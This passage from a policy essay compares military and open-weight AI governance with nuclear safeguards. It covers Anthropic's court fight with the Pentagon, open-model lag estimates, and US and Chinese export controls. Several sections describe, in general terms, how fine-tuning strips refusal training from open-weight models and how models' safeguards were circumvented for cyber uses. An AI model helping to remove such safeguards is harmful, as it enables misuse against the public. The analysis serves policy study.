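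Force may also make other states less willing to cooperate. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, writes that the Board's finding seemed to begin an escalation that culminated in the strikes. A government that expects an inspector's report to lead to an attack has reason to tell inspectors less and build deeper underground. Eslami says Iran put sites underground because of the threat of attack. That explanation is self-serving, since a state planning a weapon would dig for the same reason, but outsiders now have fewer ways to tell a state protecting civil sites from one planning a weapon.

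Negotiators face the same gap in knowledge. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out that without inspectors, diplomats have to rely on their own countries' intelligence, so they have no agreed facts to start from. A new deal would have to settle what happens to the 440.9 kilograms, and Iran may be the only country that knows how much of it remains.

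## Do restrictions on military use of commercial AI hold?

A developer can enforce a ban on military use only while it can see and control what its customers do with the model. Once the weights are on somebody else's machines, the developer cannot check whether they follow the ban. Even if the developer keeps control, the military may buy a different model. The best-documented test is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Anthropic refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude, and the department began removing Claude from its systems.

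### From commercial product to military system

The simplest route is to buy the model. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). National-security users have had dedicated versions, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

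Defence contractors also sell the government products with Claude built in. By January 2026 the usage policy for these customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. According to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" during the war with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions. That phrase could cover anything from translation to choosing targets.

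An army that wants no dealings with the developer can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on its own manuals, reports and messages.

None of these routes involves a physical conversion. Reactor fuel needs further enrichment before a state can use it in a weapon, and inspectors may notice the work. A language model can switch from summarising hospital records to summarising intercepted messages on the same chips. Fine-tuning is the nearest equivalent to further enrichment, but it is optional and leaves the civil version of the model intact.

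Sometimes the model's own refusals are the only obstacle to a use. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. A company can therefore offer stricter or more permissive versions of its product to different customers, and an observer who knows only that an agency "uses Claude" cannot tell which version it has.

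### Open models: papers, tenders and fielded systems

In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on ChatBIT, a question-answering tool for military use that they had built by fine-tuning an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and when Reuters reported on the paper that November, Meta called the use unauthorised. It could do little else, because the researchers already had the model's weights. Within days Meta announced an exception to the ban for American national-security agencies and their contractors.

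Llama's licence did not stop military researchers from experimenting with the model, though this does not prove that any Chinese unit used ChatBIT. ChatBIT was also weak by today's standards.

More recent evidence concerns Chinese models, especially DeepSeek. In October 2025 Reuters published a review of research papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters found about a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, had unveiled a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek in February. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the records had been built.

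Tenders are better evidence of military demand than papers because the buyer intends to spend money. But a tender may fail, or produce only an AI assistant for office work at headquarters. Norinco's vehicle is the closest to a fielded system, though manufacturers unveil products partly to advertise them. It is reasonable to conclude that the Chinese military wants these models and is buying systems based on them, but how much its units depend on them in operations is unknown. The American evidence is firmer mainly because both sides had to produce their records in a lawsuit.

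DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which does not restrict what the model is used for, so an army can use R1 without breaking any promise to the developer. A developer cannot enforce a ban like Meta's on a downloaded copy, and a user who worries about breaking the ban can choose a model without one.

### What a developer can see and stop

Hosted models are easier to control, but that control depends on who hosts them. Lin's order describes three protections on the commercial version of Claude: Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy.

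Much of this is missing from Claude Gov. It has a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but the monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the department's requests. Once a model is on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The order calls the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit".

| How the customer gets the model | What the developer can see | What it can do about a forbidden use |
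|---|---|---|
| Commercial service with the developer's safeguards | Activity that the safeguards flag | Block the request or cut off the customer |
| Claude Gov on military systems | Neither the requests nor the risk scores | Rely on the contract, or decline to supply the next model |
| Downloaded open-weight copy | Nothing | Take legal action over the licence, if it finds out |

The third layer, training, differs from the other two because its effects stay in the weights wherever the model is copied. A model trained to refuse a task will tend to refuse it on a classified network too. But users of an open-weight model can remove much of that training by fine-tuning, and a government customer can ask for a version with fewer refusals or decline to buy.

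Nothing in the order suggests that the department broke Anthropic's two limits while they were in force. But this is weak evidence that it kept to them, since Anthropic had no way of knowing whether it did. The company was in a worse position than the IAEA at a declared plant, where inspectors can compare the operator's records with their own measurements.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

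In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and to let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

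Anthropic had a separate reason for each ban. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. This technical objection would weaken as the models improved, but its objection to surveillance would not weaken in the same way. The company argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so it could be unwilling to support a use even if that use was lawful. Agreeing to "all lawful uses" would prevent it from refusing such uses.

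The department's main argument was about who decides how the military uses AI. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, and said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote in a memo that the company's terms would constrain the department beyond what the law requires. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supported the government in court, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

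The story about the telephone call is the strongest part of the Pentagon's case. No commander could rely on a system if using it in an emergency depended on reaching a company executive. Michael's claim that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation is much weaker, because the company submitted evidence that it lacked the access to do so and the government did not rebut that evidence.

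On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without restrictions. Lin observes that the first threat treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the latest draft contract.

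### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. Anthropic (2026) identifies the laws in its appeal brief as section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41. The challenge to the designation under section 3252 went to Lin in San Francisco, and the challenge to the one under section 4713 went to a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic won the first case and has so far lost the second.

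Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also held that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a system. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but ruled that it could not punish Anthropic. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

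The Washington court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had acted reasonably and had not retaliated after Anthropic refused to allow the two uses. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority relied on the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. The judges had no reason to doubt its good intentions, but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

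The two rulings differ partly because the judges focused on different safeguards. Lin focused on the usage policy, a contract term that cannot make a model stop working, while the majority in Washington was concerned with training, which can make it stop. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Katsas at the May hearing as worrying that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box".

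The majority is right that a restriction inside the weights could make a model fail at a bad moment, and that no test can cover every situation. But the department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and a deployed model does not change by itself. Every supplier's models are also unpredictable in this way. Anthropic differed in openly insisting on limits. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

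The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which is weak evidence for a forecast.

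For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and may forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. It is less clear how far the ban restricts contractors' internal use of Claude. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that the Justice Department told Lin's court a contractor could still use Claude as a tool for writing military software. That statement concerned the designation that Lin has since struck down, and the government may interpret the surviving one more strictly.

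### Did Anthropic's limits hold?

Anthropic's limits held in the narrow sense that it never signed the clause, but they did not stop the Pentagon from obtaining a model without them. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that the safety measures in that agreement were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor.

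American control over reactor fuel restrained Sweden and Taiwan because they had few other places to buy it. A supplier of AI models has much less leverage if several competitors sell something similar. It has more if its next model is clearly better than theirs, because a deployed Claude cannot be updated like ordinary software and the customer has to replace it with a new model. The US government's behaviour fits this. While it was fighting Anthropic in court, it was also discussing how to use Mythos, the company's new model with advanced cyber skills. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

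Other developers now have to consider what they could lose by setting their own limits. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief supporting Anthropic, in which 17 former officials argued that no company can keep a commitment to safety if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. A developer that accepted "all lawful uses" from the start would have avoided the dispute, though one case cannot show how other companies will react.

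The government has other means of pressure. In June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models (Masnick, 2026). *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael has ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

### Laws that exempt the military

The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law, would not make up for weak contracts and licences, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion applies to any kind of organisation, including private arms companies. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

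The EU excluded military AI from the AI Act because its treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the more appropriate framework for military AI. The exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for military purposes, so a system that a company sells for both civil and military purposes stays within the Act. The maker of a general-purpose model therefore keeps its duties to civil customers even if it signs a contract with a defence ministry, though the ministry's own use of the model is exempt.

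The NPT gives governments the opposite incentive to the AI Act. A state that wants the protection of Article IV has to present its enrichment plant as peaceful and accept inspectors in return. Under the AI Act, labelling a system as military exempts it from the obligations that apply to peaceful ones.

Nuclear safeguards and the EU's AI Act both have military exemptions. A state may withdraw uranium from safeguards to fuel a submarine, but it has to notify the IAEA first and still may not build a bomb. Under the AI Act, a defence ministry can adapt a civil model without telling the EU's regulators, and the Act does not prohibit any military use.

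### What there would be to verify

If a government promised to use a commercial model only for civil purposes, inspectors could not check this with material accounting, which depends on finding that something is missing. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the civil account would still balance while a second copy ran on a military network.

Inspectors would have to read the model's requests and outputs to see what it was doing. In a military setting many of these would be secret, and even Anthropic, the supplier, could not see them. The civil regulator could not intervene either, because its authority ends where exclusively military use begins. It might hold a useful file on what the civil version of the model can do, much as the IAEA holds the design of a declared plant, but the file would not show where the copies of the model are.

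Agreeing on what counts as military would also be hard. An army uses language models for payroll, medical records and translation as well as for planning attacks. Banning all of these uses would be unpopular and pointless, but banning only "weapons use" would require telling very similar requests apart. For example, offensive and defensive cyber work may both begin by asking a model to find a flaw in the same program.

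Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance and on weapons that fire without human approval, avoid part of this problem because they cover particular uses rather than all military work. They resemble the NPT's ban on nuclear explosives, which applies whatever the explosive's purpose. But inspectors can find a nuclear explosive, whereas whether a weapon fires without human approval may depend on a software setting that its owner can change after the inspectors leave. Mass surveillance may also look like any other database search from outside.

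Some facts about military adoption are still easy enough to check. Published tenders, developers' statements about which governments they supply, and contracts produced under court order can show that a military has acquired a model and on what terms, but not whether it has kept to those terms. If a military has downloaded an open-weight model, there may be no tender or contract to find.

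## Can the spread of open-weight models be controlled?

Governments can control an open-weight model only before its developer publishes the weights. After that, copies exist on machines nobody has a list of, and no order to the developer can bring them back. Controls can still delay when open models match the best closed ones, or limit what an open model can do at release. Recent independent estimates of that delay mostly fall between four and eight months.

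### Why a release is irreversible

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as coming with "no undo button". A model with two trillion parameters, which is very large, takes up about two terabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly for almost nothing and pass it on, as can each recipient.

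Nobody can count the copies either. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads, but the number of copies in use could be higher or lower. Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, and a single download can be copied thousands of times without any website recording it. Inspectors could not account for these models as the IAEA accounts for uranium, because they would have no initial count to start from.

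Publishing a model's weights also makes its safeguards much harder to maintain. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer of an open model cannot keep improving its safeguards as people find ways around them.

AISI says that anyone who has a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily, and the refusals of recent open models barely hindered AISI's own tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts thousands of modified versions whose safeguards people have deliberately removed. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for an innocent purpose, and standard tests often miss the change.

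Running a large model is much harder than storing it. The two-terabyte model would need more than ten high-end data-centre chips just to hold its parameters in memory. A user without such chips has to rent them or choose a smaller model that runs on an ordinary computer. Companies that rent out chips or host models can therefore still refuse some users. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can work after a model is published, but only at the right choke points.

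### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Evaluators measure the lag between open and closed models as the time since a closed model first matched today's best open model. Their estimates differ because they use different tests and compare different groups of models.

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares leading American models with leading Chinese ones. This is nearly the same comparison, because the best Chinese models are mostly open and the best American ones are closed. AISI's estimate covers only cyber skills.

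| Evaluator | What it tested | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it chose itself | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| CAISI | Five fields, including science and software | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Overall capabilities | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
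| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 come from its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June.

DeepSeek's own estimate is the least reliable. A developer can choose tests on which its model does well, and questions from public tests can end up in the training data. CAISI committed to a set of tests before it saw the results, and two of them were not public. On a public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 per cent of the problems, compared with 92 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On CAISI's unpublished software test, it scored 44 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for Opus 4.6.

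CAISI combines its tests by a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then puts abilities on a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model should therefore succeed about a quarter of the time and GPT-5.5 about four-fifths of the time. A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what a model can do.

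The lag has probably shrunk. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber skills through most of 2025, and its latest figure is 4 to 7 months.

### What the lag buys

AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. People who defend computer networks can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have an open model that is equally good at exploiting them. Like breakout time, the lag measures how much warning there is, but it starts whenever somebody releases a better closed model.

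In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. If the lag of 4 to 7 months applied to them, open models would have caught up between August and November, but AISI warns against this kind of prediction because its measurements compare open models with closed ones from before the jump. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

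Open-weight models' lag behind closed models protects defenders less because open-weight models are cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's, although repetition does not help if the model lacks the skill for a particular step. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not measure how well any of these models would do against a company watching for intruders.

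Closed developers may be able to lengthen the lag before open-weight models catch up. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes defences that Anthropic introduced in October after reporting industrial-scale distillation attempts. A developer can also give a new model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Both measures depend on the weights staying secret.

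### What a biology trial can and cannot show

A short lag is dangerous only if the models give real help to people who want to do harm. The best experimental evidence in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, one group with access to AI models and the other with only the internet. The main outcome was completing the whole sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it, which was not a significant difference.

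The trial's results are reassuring about the models it tested. They suggest that good written advice does not make a beginner competent in the laboratory. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform people with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

The trial provides limited evidence even about mid-2025 models. So few people finished in either group that AI would have had to more than triple the completion rate for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect. The trial could easily have missed a smaller but still serious effect. The participants were also novices, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI would help someone with laboratory training.

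The trial cannot establish what later models can do. If open models were four to eight months behind, they reached the mid-2025 level around the beginning of 2026, so the trial is more relevant to the open models of early 2026 than to those at the end of the year. This comparison is rough because the lag estimates do not come from laboratory work. Özcan and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which found broad agreement that future models would probably give significant help to motivated users with average expertise. The trial does not refute that forecast, but it is a good reason to test the forecast in laboratories rather than rely on exam scores.

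### American controls on closed models

In January 2025 the Biden administration created a licensing requirement for exporting the weights of advanced closed models. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations and to exports to every country, with a presumption of refusal outside a short list of allies. It also applied to models that foreigners trained abroad on American chips. But as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, the rule exempted models whose weights were already public.

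The exemption made some sense, because a licence cannot prevent the spread of something that anyone can download. It also meant the rule could help prevent a secret sale or transfer of weights, but not their open release. A developer could avoid the rule by publishing the weights, although a company that sells access to its best model would rarely want to.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, but it did not remove the text from the regulations. Many accounts nevertheless describe the rule as rescinded. National Law Review found the text still in the regulations in July 2026 and noted that officials could revive the controls on weights without notice. The department had promised to replace the rule by the end of September 2026, again without consulting the public first.

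The department instead acted against one company. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, officials had reportedly heard that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and reach their full cyber capabilities. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

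The government partly reversed this within three weeks. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. In late July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions.

The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that companies had relied on three opinions, issued by the department between 2009 and 2014, for the view that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has asked a court to strike down the order.

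Whatever the courts decide, the episode shows that a government can stop access to a closed model almost everywhere at once. The same letter would not have stopped access to a model whose weights were already public. American export controls therefore have most effect on closed models, which are already the easiest to control, and may push customers towards open-weight ones. After the June letter, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that depended on them.

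### China's draft export catalogue

China could have more influence over open release than the United States, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Exporters would need a licence for the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights, source code and architecture.

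| | US rule of January 2025 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations | At least 10^26 operations, or at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten by some measure |
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Not covered | Not covered |
| Weights already public | Exempt | Exempt |
| Publishing new weights | Exempt | May qualify for automatic approval |
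| Latest known status | Unenforced since May 2025, but still in the regulations in July 2026 | Still a proposal on 3 December 2026, with temporary registration in force |

The three thresholds would cover very different numbers of models. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had at least two trillion parameters, but a developer can avoid the parameter threshold by making its next model slightly smaller. The top-ten test is the broadest, since a model may qualify on overall performance, safety, training efficiency or usage, and the draft does not specify whose ranking counts.

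The draft's effect on a developer that wants to publish a new model is less clear. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that technology is no longer controlled once it is in the public domain, and that open-sourcing may also qualify for "automatic authorization". The second provision would hardly be necessary if publication never needed approval. In *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, a researcher writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times describes the process as "immediate approval upon filing". But in Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), the analyst Alex Colville considers the practical meaning unclear.

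If approval really is automatic, the rule would give Beijing a record of releases without slowing them. But because the government would receive a filing before each release, it could later start refusing some of them, which would give it the check before publication that the American rule lacked. According to ChinaTalk, the draft may speed up releases at first, because developers have a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect.

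Part of the system is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including exports already under way on that date. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, stresses that registration is separate from the proposed licences and covers licensing model weights for use abroad. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release.

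The public consultation ended on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue changes as a proposal.

Preventing misuse abroad is only one of Beijing's aims. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on advanced models mainly protect intellectual property, while others protect state security. The draft would ban exports of certain AI technology for generating malicious code, but only if it can attack especially important systems. China's government might therefore approve the publication of a model that worries other countries, or hold back a harmless one to protect a commercial lead.

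### American bans on Chinese models

American officials have also considered restricting Chinese models inside the United States. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of officials approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Americans need a licence to supply certain goods or technology to foreign organisations on the list. In July, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials were discussing cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases as ways to discourage use of Chinese models without a complete ban.

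The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a *New York Times* report that the White House preferred to ban particular models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Zhou found that by mid-October Washington had still not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation, and there were no reports in November of a ban on a particular model.

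A ban on a published model would affect law-abiding American companies most. It could reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers and might protect them from hidden flaws in the model. But it would not remove the weights from computers in other countries, and a criminal in the United States could ignore it. A ban would therefore do very little to prevent cyberattacks or biological misuse.

An article in Just Security argues that US export controls on open-weight models would end open access, because developers would have to check who their users were, and would do little about misuse within the United States. Another article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would shift the spread of open models towards Chinese ones. The second objection to a US ban on publishing models is strong as long as only one country restricts its developers.

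### What developers can do before release

Almost nothing reduces the danger after a model's weights are published, so the best time to act is before publication. One method is to filter certain dangerous facts out of the training data. Fine-tuning may undo a model's refusals, but it is harder to add knowledge that was left out of training.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models performed as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks and resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use the information if a user or a search tool supplied it. The models had about seven billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of Kimi K3, so the result may not hold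 for the largest models, which can work out more for themselves.

Filtering training data probably suits biology better than cyber security. A developer can leave out specialised biological knowledge without making the model much worse at anything else. But finding flaws in software draws on the same skill as writing and repairing it, and help with software is one of the main things customers want from a model.

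Developers can also try to make a model tamper-resistant, so that later fine-tuning does not restore abilities they have suppressed. Özcan and colleagues report criticism that such techniques damage useful abilities or do not withstand determined attacks, but consider it far too early to give up on them. AISI finds that no current approach guarantees safety but thinks combining several could reduce the risk. These methods increase the effort needed to misuse a model, but an estimate of that effort may become outdated when someone finds an easier way around them. The developer cannot then repair the copies already in circulation.

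Before deciding whether to release a model's weights, a developer can test how dangerous the model could become if modified for misuse. In 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss and tested it by fine-tuning it to carry out malicious tasks. It concluded that the model did not pose "substantially" greater danger than existing ones, and released it. Özcan and colleagues object that because each developer compares its model with those already available, a series of releases can raise the danger considerably even if no single release adds much. This problem resembles nuclear creep-out. A fixed limit on what an open model may do would avoid it, but no common standard sets one.

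Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed release. The more capable a model is, the more evidence of safety its developer would need before publishing it. For the most dangerous models, only verified users might receive the weights, and only for approved purposes. This last tier needs very few recipients and good security, because any recipient could leak a copy. Letting researchers study the weights on the developer's own machines would be safer.

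A tiered system also depends on the least careful developer. Soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models calls for safeguards before release, but it is voluntary. Still, few developers would have to take part. National Law Review cites 2025 figures of 59 notable models from American organisations, 35 from Chinese ones and no more than eight from any other country. Rules in two countries could therefore cover most of the leading developers, though no rule could cover everyone who later downloads their models.

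### The case for openness

One argument for open weights is that outside researchers can examine the model itself instead of relying on the developer's account of it. Some of AISI's safety research requires access to weights. Security teams can also adapt an open model to their own systems and run it where confidential information stays private. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should preserve a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely.

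Open weights do not make a model fully transparent, because most developers keep the training data and code secret. Researchers could also study dangerous models under controlled access, without public release. But this lets the developer choose its own critics, so an independent body would need to decide who gets access.

Open-weight models also widen access. Most universities, small companies and governments cannot afford to train an advanced model, but they can adapt an open one to a local language or a specialised task. A hosted service may also be cheap, but it gives them less freedom to change the model or keep their data on their own systems. Many could do this work well with a model some months behind the best, so delaying the release of only the most capable models would harm these users much less than a general ban.

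The argument about dependence became stronger in June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost access to two models because of a letter to the company. Nobody else can withdraw or alter a copy of an open-weight model that a hospital or ministry runs on its own machines. This irreversibility makes open release risky, but it is an advantage for honest users.

This independence has limits because users still depend on others for better versions. Many national AI projects build on American or Chinese open models. The United Arab Emirates, for example, built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen. If relations with the supplier break down, a country can keep the model it has, but its copy will fall behind newer versions.

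Commercial interests influence both sides of the debate. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft sells access to them. OpenAI also signed, but the *New York Times* reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which undercut their prices. These interests are a reason to prefer evidence from evaluators who sell neither open nor closed models, though having an interest does not make an argument wrong.

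The best reply to the letter, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that banning open models is a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. For most models this would mean testing before publishing. For a model with serious offensive abilities, it could mean waiting until defenders had time to prepare. Waiting has drawbacks, especially for people who cannot use the closed alternatives, but a developer can reverse a decision to wait, unlike a decision to publish the weights.

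## Can commercial computing power be monitored like nuclear material?

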